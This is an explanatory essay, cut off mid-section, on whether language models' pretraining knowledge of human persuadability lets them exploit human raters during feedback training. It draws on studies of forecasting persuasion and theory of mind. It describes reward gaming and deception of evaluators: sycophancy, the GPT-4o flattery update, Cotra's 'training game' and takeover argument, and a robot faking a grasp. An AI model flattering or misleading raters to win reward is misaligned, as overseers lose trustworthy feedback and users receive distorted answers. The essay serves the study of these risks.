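# Does What Language Models Learn About Human Persuadability Make It Easy for Them to Exploit Their Raters?

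## The claim and the training process it concerns

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Companies turn such models into assistants like ChatGPT by training them further on human judgments. People compare or grade the model's answers, and the training makes answers like the favored ones more likely. These raters can give a bad answer a good grade because they like to hear that they are right, tend to trust a confident tone, and often have no time to check.

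Some researchers suspect that language models are unusually able to earn grades by exploiting human graders' mistakes, because the text they are first trained on is full of people persuading, flattering and misleading one another. If the researchers are right, a model already has this ability before human grading begins.

### From text predictor to assistant

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The resulting base model is poor at conversation. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention a governor, a senator, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. The output includes the right answer, but the model is continuing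 a web page rather than answering a question.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a language model to answer prompts. People write good replies to example prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-word objective used in pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the training procedure that became standard and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors after a screening test, and their SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts.

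The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that scores any answer according to how much a contractor would probably like it. In the last stage, the language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. No person graded answers in that stage, so the language model was trained to satisfy a prediction of the contractors' preferences.

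This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes a common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Here, "feedback training" means both methods and any other stage that raises the probability of answers people rate highly. A "rater" is anyone whose judgments are used in that training, including ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broadly similar process for ChatGPT, whose mixture of reward signals has at times included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

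Some later training does not use human ratings. Lambert describes a newer stage that rewards answers a program can verify, for example in mathematics, so raters' errors cannot affect it.

Feedback training also does a good deal of what its designers want. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt it made things up in 21 percent of cases against GPT-3's 41. Ratings do track quality, on the whole. Ouyang and colleagues were careful about what else they track: the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they did not claim that it captures "human values" in any broader sense. (How that group differs from the public, and under what conditions it works, is a subject of its own.)

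### Rater exploitation

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. One answer is "The Suez Canal opened in 1859." Another is "I think it was 1869, though I may be confusing that with the start of construction, so it's worth checking." The second is correct, and 1859 is the year construction began. A rater with a minute and no reference to check picks the first because it sounds more knowledgeable. A reward model trained on thousands of choices like this learns to reward confidence separately from accuracy.

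Rater exploitation means gaining higher ratings through a systematic error by the raters rather than through a better answer. If the errors were random, the reward model would find no pattern in them and the language model could not gain from them. A shared preference for confident answers is a pattern, and it is hard to train away because confident answers are more often correct in many settings. The definition does not require the model to intend to exploit its raters.

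The most studied form of rater exploitation is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis, treats sycophancy as part of what people prefer, so a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would still reproduce it.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Users had liked the new model in small trials before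 the launch. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed, but users' approval did differ from the company's own judgment of quality, and the company at first followed the users' approval.

### The claim in four steps

1. Ordinary text carries regularities of human judgment: what reassures people, which excuses they accept, what manner they take for expertise.
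2. A model that predicts such text well can therefore predict what will please or mislead a reader.
3. Some of the answers that the model produces before feedback training already please or mislead in these ways, though nobody asked for that.
4. Feedback training then has only to raise the probability of those answers. It has nothing to discover.

If all four steps hold, exploiting raters takes few samples and little optimization. The third step matters so much because the amount of training needed depends largely on a behavior's base rate, which is the probability that the model shows it before feedback training begins. If one answer in twenty flatters the user, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of twenty sampled answers does, so raters see the behavior almost immediately and can start rewarding it. If the rate is one in a million, a developer needs roughly 700,000 samples for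 an even chance of seeing it once.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. The first might fail because the text contains little about the particular errors of people who grade chatbot answers quickly, since hardly anyone did this when most of the text was written. The second might fail if a model learns the vocabulary of persuasion but not what actually persuades people. The third might fail because a model could predict that flattery pleases people and still answer a question about train times by simply giving the times. The fourth fails wherever raters give the behavior lower scores, because training then makes the behavior less common instead of more common.

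Researchers can measure three different things: what a model can predict, what it already does unprompted, and what training rewards. They measure the first by asking the model directly, for example, which of two appeals will raise more money. They measure the second by asking it ordinary questions and counting how often it flatters or shows false confidence. The third depends mainly on raters and reward models, and researchers measure it by comparing the scores of answers with and without the behavior. People often confuse the three, treating an impressive forecasting result as evidence that a model manipulates, or a chatbot's flattery as evidence that feedback training caused it, when the base model may have flattered just as much.

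### Where the argument comes from

Much of the reasoning goes back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. But the footage also looks good if a thief leaves a convincing fake or tampers with the camera. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The report is about how to extract this information. Its first attempt is to add a second component, a "reporter", and train it on human answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

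Two very different reporters are consistent with that training. The "direct translator" reads the answer from the predictor's representation of events. The "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the footage would reach. The two give the same answers where people judge correctly. Where people err, the simulator scores better because it repeats their mistake, while the translator's correct answer is marked wrong.

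A penalty on complexity might seem to favor honesty, because the simulator has to contain an entire model of how people draw conclusions, whereas the translator needs only a way to look up each human concept. Christiano and colleagues answer that the complexity of modeling a person stays fixed, while translation can become harder without limit as the predictor grows more elaborate. With a language model, the penalty may favor the simulator even more, since pretraining on human writing has already produced much of the model of people. The four-step claim depends on this extension to language models, which the report does not establish. The report looks for any conceivable case in which a training scheme fails, regardless of how likely the case is, and it studies a question-answering attachment to a predictor, which is quite different from a chatbot whose own replies people grade.

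Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, moved the idea closer to ordinary feedback training in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a single model, "Alex", first on prediction, then on imitating people at computers, then by reinforcement learning on human ratings across a wide range of tasks. Her account of pretraining contains an early form of the claim's first two steps. She argues that a model can't predict many genres of text very accurately with only crude statistics or memorization, so it is pushed to learn deeper principles, including "intuitive psychology". In her scenario, by the end of training Alex understands its raters about as well as a literature student understands which political opinions the professor rewards with higher marks.

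Whenever evaluators hold a false belief, the honest answer receives less reward than the one they expect. Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game", which means making one's behavior look as desirable as possible to the people in charge while knowingly disregarding their intent wherever it conflicts with reward. She thinks more thoughtful raters would change which errors are rewarded but would not remove the incentive to play the training game. *When your AIs deceive you*, a summary of later theoretical work on RLHF, uses the term "deceptive inflation" for one outcome of training on what looks good to an evaluator, in which the system's performance appears better than it is.

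Cotra's conclusion, that an AI takeover is more likely than not, rests on three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, this kind of training scales far enough to automate science, and developers take only basic precautions. She adopts the first and last for the sake of discussion, without asserting them. The claim about raters is much more modest. Alex, the model in her scenario, makes plans and understands its own situation, but the claim about raters requires neither, because a rater who picks the more flattering of two answers selects for flattery whether or not the model was trying to flatter. One can therefore reject most of Cotra's story and still accept all four steps of the claim about raters.

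### Two doubts

One doubt about the claim is that a model may not use what it knows. Cotra herself gives the example of GPT-3, whose training text included plenty about language models and OpenAI. With the right prompt, GPT-3 would describe itself as a language model trained by OpenAI, yet it could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training. The example is old, and it bears on raters only by analogy because it concerns a model's knowledge of itself. But the analogy is fair, since a model that has absorbed many accounts of salesmanship may still not apply them when answering a question about the Suez Canal.

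Lambert describes a contrary view, the elicitation theory of post-training, which holds that later training mostly draws out potential the base model already has, by amplifying its valuable behaviors. He cites a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers changed only the post-training. If training can bring out abilities that a base model has but doesn't use, it can presumably bring out skill at pleasing people too, because feedback training amplifies whatever scores well, valuable or not. But Lambert thinks the theory probably holds only for lighter post-training. Leading models now go through far more reinforcement learning than they once did, and heavy training could teach a model ways of impressing raters that its base model never showed. The base rate would then be a poor guide to the trained model's behavior.

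The other doubt is that selection may find raters' errors with no help from prior knowledge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes joint work with DeepMind on simulated robots that began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and the program inferred a reward function from the choices. This method taught a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. It also produced a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The robot had learned nothing from text about how people see. It arrived at this behavior by trial and error, which worked because its evaluators could not judge depth in a flat video. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a guide to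 depth, so helping raters judge more accurately is another way to address such errors.

The robot example shows that a system can exploit raters without prior knowledge of people, but not how much such knowledge speeds up exploitation. A robot arm moving at random will sometimes block the camera, but randomly chosen words will almost never form a flattering sentence. Every answer a rater sees is fluent because of pretraining, so the question to test is whether knowledge of persuasion makes exploitation easier than general command of language alone does. Ideally, the test would compare two models that differ only in their knowledge of persuasion.

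### Which evidence bears on which step

The first step depends on how much flattery and attention-seeking the training text contains, and on what models learn from it. Experiments that ask models to predict which messages will change people's minds test the second step, as do tests of whether models can infer what someone believes. Some of these belief tests also check whether a model acts on what it infers. Measurements of sycophancy before and after feedback training give evidence about the third step and help separate it from the fourth.

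The fourth step can be studied mathematically, through the reweighting of answers, and experimentally, through training runs that reward models for winning the approval of hurried evaluators or of users. Comparisons between raters and the public matter to the second and fourth steps, because a model that has learned about people in general may be wrong about the few who grade it. Persuasion trials address the first doubt by measuring how much persuasive skill extra training adds after pretraining. Attempts to remove knowledge of persuasion from training text come closest to the comparison needed to test the second doubt.

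## Forecasting which messages will change people's minds

The claim's second step is that a model can predict what will please or mislead a reader. Researchers can test something close to this by having the model forecast the results of randomized experiments. These experiments randomly assign people to read a message or not, so any systematic difference between the groups' later answers comes from the message. That difference is the message's treatment effect.

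A forecaster may be good at ranking messages by how well they will work, estimating how large their effects will be, or matching messages to audiences. Ranking matters most for exploiting raters, because an answer only has to be liked better than the alternatives, by any margin. Estimating effect sizes matters when an answer has qualities that push its rating in opposite directions, such as flattery that raises it and a visible mistake that lowers it. Matching messages to audiences would help a model that adapted its answers to each rater.

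### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known test of this kind appears in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. It circulated as a working paper in 2024, and *Nature* published an enlarged version, with Ashokkumar as lead author, in July 2026. The team gathered an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, recording their design and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to report only the effects that turned out well. In the *Nature* version, the archive covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

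The team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate the experiment. They gave it a profile of an imaginary participant (age, education, ethnicity, gender, political party and general outlook), whatever participants in one condition had read, and the survey question with its answer scale. GPT-4 then estimated how such a person would answer. The team repeated this for a representative range of profiles and for the different conditions, then compared the simulated answers across conditions.

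Suppose an experiment measures support for a carbon tax on a scale from 0 to 100. Simulated participants who read an argument about jobs average 56, and those who read nothing average 52, so the forecast effect is 4 points. If the real averages were 48 and 46, the real effect was 2 points. The simulation overestimates support in both groups and doubles the argument's effect, but it predicts the right direction. If the experiment tested several arguments, the simulation might also rank their effects correctly.

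The forecast comes from differences between GPT-4's simulated answers, rather than from asking it which message would work. It therefore depends on the model's ability to simulate what different people would say after reading different messages. The claim that language models can easily exploit their raters requires a fairly similar ability.

In the working paper, the forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The *Nature* version also found a strong correlation, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Pooled forecasts are hard to match because averaging many people's guesses cancels some of their individual errors. Steve Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, notes that GPT-4's forecasts and the human ones combined were more accurate than either alone,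 so the two presumably make somewhat different mistakes.

GPT-4 was much worse at judging the size of effects. It forecast effects roughly twice as large as the real ones, and human forecasters showed the same pattern, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz. A correlation can't reveal this error because it stays the same if every forecast doubles, so a forecaster who ranks effects well can have a very high correlation and still have a poor idea of how much any message matters.

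The correlation across 70 experiments may also overstate how well GPT-4 can rank messages. A forecaster who knows that people shift more readily on an unfamiliar regulation than on abortion will get part of the correlation from that alone, even if they can't tell which of two arguments about the regulation is better. Megastudies are a harder test because they compare many interventions on a shared outcome, which is more like choosing among possible answers to one prompt. In the 15 megastudies the team assembled, with 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. The drop is hard to interpret because the megastudies also included field experiments, which often measure what people do rather than what they say.

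The team also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages may still help someone find the most damaging ones in an existing collection. Refusal training changes what a model will write, but it may not remove the model's ability to predict readers' reactions.

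### How much of this comes from pretraining

GPT-4 might have forecast well because its training data included the results. The team checked this with studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended. In the working paper, the correlation for those studies was 0.90, slightly higher than for the rest. Writing new questions can also rule out recall. In work covered by TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, GPT-4 predicted the pattern of a group's answers before anyone had responded.

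GPT-4 had already been through feedback training, so ruling out recall does not show that the ability came from pretraining. The original GPT-3 is more useful here because OpenAI released it as a plain text predictor. Argyle and colleagues used its largest, 175-billion-parameter version to simulate participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. They turned each participant's survey answers into a short "backstory" and had GPT-3 complete it with a vote in the 2012, 2016 or 2020 presidential election. The simulated votes closely matched the real ones.

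So pretraining alone can produce realistic survey answers. But the task was easier than it sounds, because a backstory that includes a person's party nearly determines their vote. Argyle and colleagues also asked GPT-3 what a kind of person thinks, but didn't ask how a message would change those views.

Binz and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2026, covered in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioral experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. They then compared the base models in three open families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3, with versions that had been trained further. They scored each model on the probability it gave to the answers participants chose.

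The base models predicted people better in nearly every pairing. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning fell furthest behind, followed by those tuned to follow instructions. Assistants tend to give less varied answers than people do, which would lower their scores on this measure, but they also made fewer correct predictions on tasks with a fixed set of options. In the Qwen family, each generation's base model predicted people better than its predecessor, while the gap between base and assistant grew. Binz and colleagues suggest that later training pushes models away from human language and toward answers that are more agreeable or more correct by some norm.

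This is the best evidence here that knowledge of how people respond comes from pretraining, not from later training. An assistant would score lower even if it still had this knowledge, because its makers trained it to avoid answering like a mistaken person.

Not every model trained on human text has this knowledge in usable form. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared how well two OpenAI models and 119 human experts forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The aggregated forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, which did hardly better than guessing.

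Both models had been through feedback training, so its presence can't explain the difference. GPT-3.5 had surely also been trained on a great deal of text about emotion and gender. That was evidently not enough, and GPT-4's score suggests that more capable models overcome this limitation. But this is a single experiment, and OpenAI changed too much between the two models to tell which change mattered. In a second study, Lippert and colleagues found that university participants' forecasts became significantly more accurate when they could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4.

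Further training on human answers makes models better at predicting how people answer surveys, which suggests that pretraining doesn't teach them everything about it. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In the conference version of the paper, their best model's predictions for entirely new studies were 36 percent closer to the distribution of human answers than those of Qwen2.5-14B, the model they started from. Another version of the paper reports 26 percent. The improvement was 71 percent when they trained on some conditions of a study and predicted the others.

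Pretraining therefore leaves much to learn, and a model learns fastest from data on people in the situation it has to predict. Raters' judgments in feedback training are roughly that kind of data. But Kolluri and colleagues measured how closely simulated answers resembled human ones, and a model can get better at this without getting better at forecasting a message's effect.

### Realistic answers and accurate effects

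In the carbon tax example, the real averages are 46 without the argument and 48 with it, so the argument's effect is 2 points. One simulation gives 45 and 53, and another gives 70 and 72. The first is far more realistic, since it misses the real averages by 1 and 5 points while the second misses both by 24. But the first puts the effect at 8 points, four times too high, while the second gets it exactly right. Subtracting the averages cancels an error that is the same in both groups, but any difference between the two groups' errors becomes an error in the estimated effect.

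Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether realism and accuracy go together. They used an international experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 climate change interventions or none. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant from that person's profile. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policy, and a measure of pro-environmental action, all converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

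Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions on the same background variables. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, close to the regressions' 23.0 and 23.7. On treatment effects, the models were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji had fitted them to human data, while the models worked from the profiles and the text of the interventions. Still, the two methods would have looked about equally good if judged only on the realism of the simulated answers.

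Improving realism sometimes made the forecasts much worse. When Li and Ji showed three models example answers from similar participants, realism rose for all three, but the error in their predicted treatment effects also rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's forecasts of action, it rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A different prompt, which had the models reason through a psychological theory of how values and beliefs lead to norms of behavior, reduced this error in eight of nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but had a mixed influence on realism. Across countries, the correlation between error in realism and error in treatment effects was 0.10. Realism and forecast accuracy also diverged in two other cross-national experiments.

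The models did worst on action, and Li and Ji traced part of the reason. Among the human participants, belief in climate change and pro-environmental action were barely related, with a correlation of 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and with the theory prompt it was 0.75. The model seems to overstate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive force. The forecasts for belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but those for action did not. Removing the persuasive force from a message about scientific consensus raised its forecast effect on action by about 3.5 points.

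The failure to forecast action weakens the claim about raters less than the other errors do. Giving a rating takes almost no effort, so it is more like answering an attitude question than giving up time or money. Forecasts of action would matter more for a model whose reward depended on getting people to do something.

These were also small, cheap models, well behind the best of 2026.

### Forecasts outside the survey

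In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Hu and Lu tested whether GPT models could predict the results of field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. Claude 3 Opus extracted the setup and conclusions of 276 experiments. For each of the 1,261 conclusions, it also wrote a reversed version and one claiming no relationship. For example, if an experiment found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that they increase it and that they make no difference. The GPT models then had to pick the true conclusion, given only the setup.

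The model was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. This score measures only whether it predicted the direction of an effect, because Chen and colleagues judged size still too difficult to predict and removed precise numbers from the conclusions. The score may also slightly overstate the model's ability. Journals seldom publish field experiments that found no effect, so "no relationship" was probably easy to rule out. Most of the papers had also been public for years before the models were trained, so the models may have already seen the results.

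The 78 percent average hides large differences between conclusions. When Chen and colleagues put the same question to GPT several times, it was right almost every time on 71 percent of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18 percent. The failures were concentrated in experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The model's predictions about people are consistent even where they are wrong, so sampling it again doesn't help. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on a research consortium's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), describes a similar result from market research. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human participants and with simulated ones. The simulated samples became consistent from week to week but did not come to match the human samples equally well.

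Newer models are better at forecasting the size of effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the public registrations and analysis plans of studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect without web access. She used only studies whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Most of the papers report randomized trials of economic interventions, so the treatment is often a program rather than a message.

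The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on the 21 latest papers, which had 862 questions. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about one mark on an exam with a standard deviation of 20 marks. Always guessing the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. Measured by squared error, which counts large misses more heavily, Astra did about 40 percent better than that guess, and GPT-5.1 did about 14 percent better on the same questions.

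The overestimation had nearly disappeared. Vivalt fitted a line through forecasts and reported effects. A slope of 1 would mean that the forecast effects were the right size on average, and a slope of 0.5 that they were twice as large as the reported effects, as GPT-4's were. The slopes for Astra and two recent Anthropic models were between 0.86 and 0.90. The models' stated ranges of uncertainty were also about right, and were wider for effects that were harder to predict. A few papers account for much of the error. Vivalt's benchmarks are mechanical rules, so the paper doesn't show how the models would compare with economists given the same documents.

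Vivalt's models had undergone extensive training after pretraining and reasoned at length before answering, so we can't attribute their accuracy to pretraining alone. This result also seems to conflict with Psych-201, where reasoning models were the worst at predicting people's answers. The most likely explanation is that predicting answers differs from predicting effects. A reasoning model may imitate a hurried, inconsistent participant poorly and still predict an intervention's average effect well. Li and Ji's theory prompt fits this explanation, since it improved predictions of effects without reliably improving realism. But neither they nor Vivalt compared how well base models and their further-trained versions predict effects.

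### Tailoring a message to its audience

The evidence is weakest on whether models can predict which message will persuade which people. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 forecast effects about equally well for most demographic groups, though somewhat better for white and Republican samples. This doesn't necessarily show skill at tailoring, because if a message moves every group by a similar amount, a forecast for the average American will be accurate for each group even if the model can't predict how the groups differ.

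A better test is whether models can predict interactions, which are cases where the effect of one factor depends on another, as when an appeal to tradition persuades older readers and annoys younger ones. Anyone tailoring messages has to predict these. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 psychology experiments using three models as the participants. According to *The AI interviewer*, an article on AI-led interviews, GPT-4 matched the human results for 76 percent of main effects and 47 percent of interactions across 154 experiments. Many of those interactions had nothing to do with audience, so the 47 percent figure is only a rough guide to how well GPT-4 could tailor messages.

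Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. A model that tailored its messages to these simulated groups would be writing for exaggerated versions of the real ones. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists five systematic distortions in digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported on a study in which the twins did not reproduce the views of the people they simulated.

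A study in *Scientific Reports* came closest to the situation of a model trying to win one person's approval. According to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, 1,511 Serbian adults looked at 56 simulated social media posts and said whether they would like, dislike, comment on or share each one, or do nothing. The researchers then gave 27 models information about each participant and had them predict the reactions. The models were right 70.7 percent of the time, while always guessing the most common reactions would have been right 79.3 percent of the time.

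The researchers then narrowed the question to like or dislike and used measures that don't reward guessing the more common answer. The best models reached a balanced accuracy of about 65.5 percent, where chance is 50, so they could tell to some degree who would dislike a post. In the first experiment, the researchers had varied how much they told the models about each participant, from basic demographics to nearly everything the participant had reported. The fuller profiles hardly improved the predictions.

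## Inferring what people believe or misjudge, and acting on it

A chatbot can flatter a user it knows nothing about, because most people like to hear that their question is thoughtful. Misleading a particular person is harder, since it depends on what that person already believes. A rater with only a vague idea of the nineteenth century will accept 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened, but one who has just read that it opened in 1869 will mark the answer down. A model that adjusted its answer to each rater would need to estimate what that rater knows.

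A confident tone or a compliment exploits a tendency most raters share, so a model can learn it as a fixed habit. Exploiting what a particular rater doesn't know takes theory of mind, the ability to infer what another person believes, wants or knows. The model also has to use that inference when choosing what to say. Recent models usually infer characters' beliefs correctly in short stories, but they are much less reliable at using those inferences.

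### False-belief tests

Psychologists test children's theory of mind with false-belief tasks. In the most familiar one, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is out of the room. The child must say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, and a child who says "the box" has confused Sally's belief with the facts. In another version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child must say what that person thinks is inside.

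In 2024 Michal Kosinski published a much-debated comparison of 11 language models with children on tasks of both kinds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote forty new tasks by hand, so that the models could not recall the answers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds do, and that Strachan and colleagues found GPT-4 at or above human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a byproduct of training, which would support the claim's second step, at least for characters in short stories.

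Ullman had already shown in 2023 that a small change could break this performance. GPT-3.5 passed the original task, but when he made the popcorn bag transparent, it failed to recognize that the person could see the contents and would no longer be fooled. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025), which surveys 58 papers, treats this as the main criticism of Kosinski's claim. A model can pass the original task with a rule such as "people believe labels", without tracking anyone's beliefs. Rules of this kind can still be useful for influencing people, since one such as "people trust a confident tone" is often right.

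Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can work through a problem in writing before answering. They were nearly perfect on the Sally story and on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes. De Haan and colleagues also wrote new tasks based on Ullman's changes, because his originals were online and may have entered the training data. The models mostly succeeded on five of the seven kinds of change and almost always failed on the other two.

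In one failure, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves it to a suitcase and leaves too. In its written reasoning, Claude identified a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. That answer seems to be wrong because the flower is in plain view, so Adu would see it on walking in. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models miss this because noticing it requires picturing the room.

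The researchers think that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of understanding. One of Claude's mistakes fits this. With reasoning switched off, Claude answered that a man who had put toys in a shoebox and written "nike shoes" on it himself would believe it held shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. If they are right, the models had this ability before their reasoning training. However, the researchers didn't test base models, and each part of their test had only a handful of stories.

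### Knowing what someone believes without using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, separated inferring a belief from using it. Their stories are two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. They asked the models three questions about the story:

- Is Mary aware of the mold?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold?
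- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

All three answers depend on Mary being unable to see into the can. The story never mentions what she sees or thinks, so the model has to infer that from ordinary knowledge about cans. Gu and colleagues had language models write 3,600 such stories about ten everyday situations in which someone lacks information, such as buying second-hand goods with hidden flaws. They kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved.

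An updated version of the paper includes GPT-5, which correctly answered 98.5 percent of the questions about awareness, 64.4 percent of those about behavior and 40.0 percent of those about whether the behavior was reasonable. GPT-4o scored 95.6, 49.5 and 15.3 percent. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent, and GPT-4o's 15.3 percent means that it consistently makes the same mistake. It seems to judge Mary as though she had read the story. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, did best on the questions about whether the behavior was reasonable, at 65.8 and 59.5 percent. But GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, so reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem.

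When Gu and colleagues reminded models of their own answers about awareness by including them in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on behavior rose from 67.0 to 96.9 percent, and its score on judgment rose from 24.9 to 84.1 percent. GPT-4o improved less on judgment, reaching 42.2 percent. A general instruction to consider the mental states of everyone involved did almost nothing. Claude could infer the relevant belief but often didn't use it unless the prompt contained it.

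This mistake would give raters some protection. A model that assumes everyone knows what it knows would expect a rater to catch a false date and mark it down. The protection is probably weak, because feedback training favors any error that raters miss, even one the model would have expected them to catch.

### Creating a belief

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could change what people believe by acting, rather than just predict what people will do. They gave each model a list of beliefs to produce in simulated people, in settings such as a hospital or a wedding reception. The model could move objects and send people from room to room, but it could not persuade anyone by talking. For example, to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't, it could let him see her go in, send him away, and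 then move her.

The models also answered questions about stories in which the same beliefs had already come about, so that understanding a false belief could be compared with producing one. Of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly on 355 but produced the beliefs on only 209. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 370 and 148. GPT-5 had no such gap, with 338 and 350, and was the only model that did better than the human participants, who used a click-and-drag version of the task.

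Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs. They suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at tasks in that format. If so, part of this skill comes from training after pretraining.

GPT-5's success here seems inconsistent with its 40 percent score on SimpleToM's judgment questions. The most likely reason is that Slater and colleagues' instructions state whose beliefs matter and what those beliefs should be, while SimpleToM's later questions never mention belief. An ordinary user's question doesn't mention the user's false beliefs either, so SimpleToM more closely resembles the situation of a model answering a rater. Both tests also predate the strongest models of 2026.

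### Persuading someone whose beliefs are unknown

A persuader in conversation usually has to find out what the other person thinks before using it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a game called MindGames, in which a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the effects and has its own preferences.

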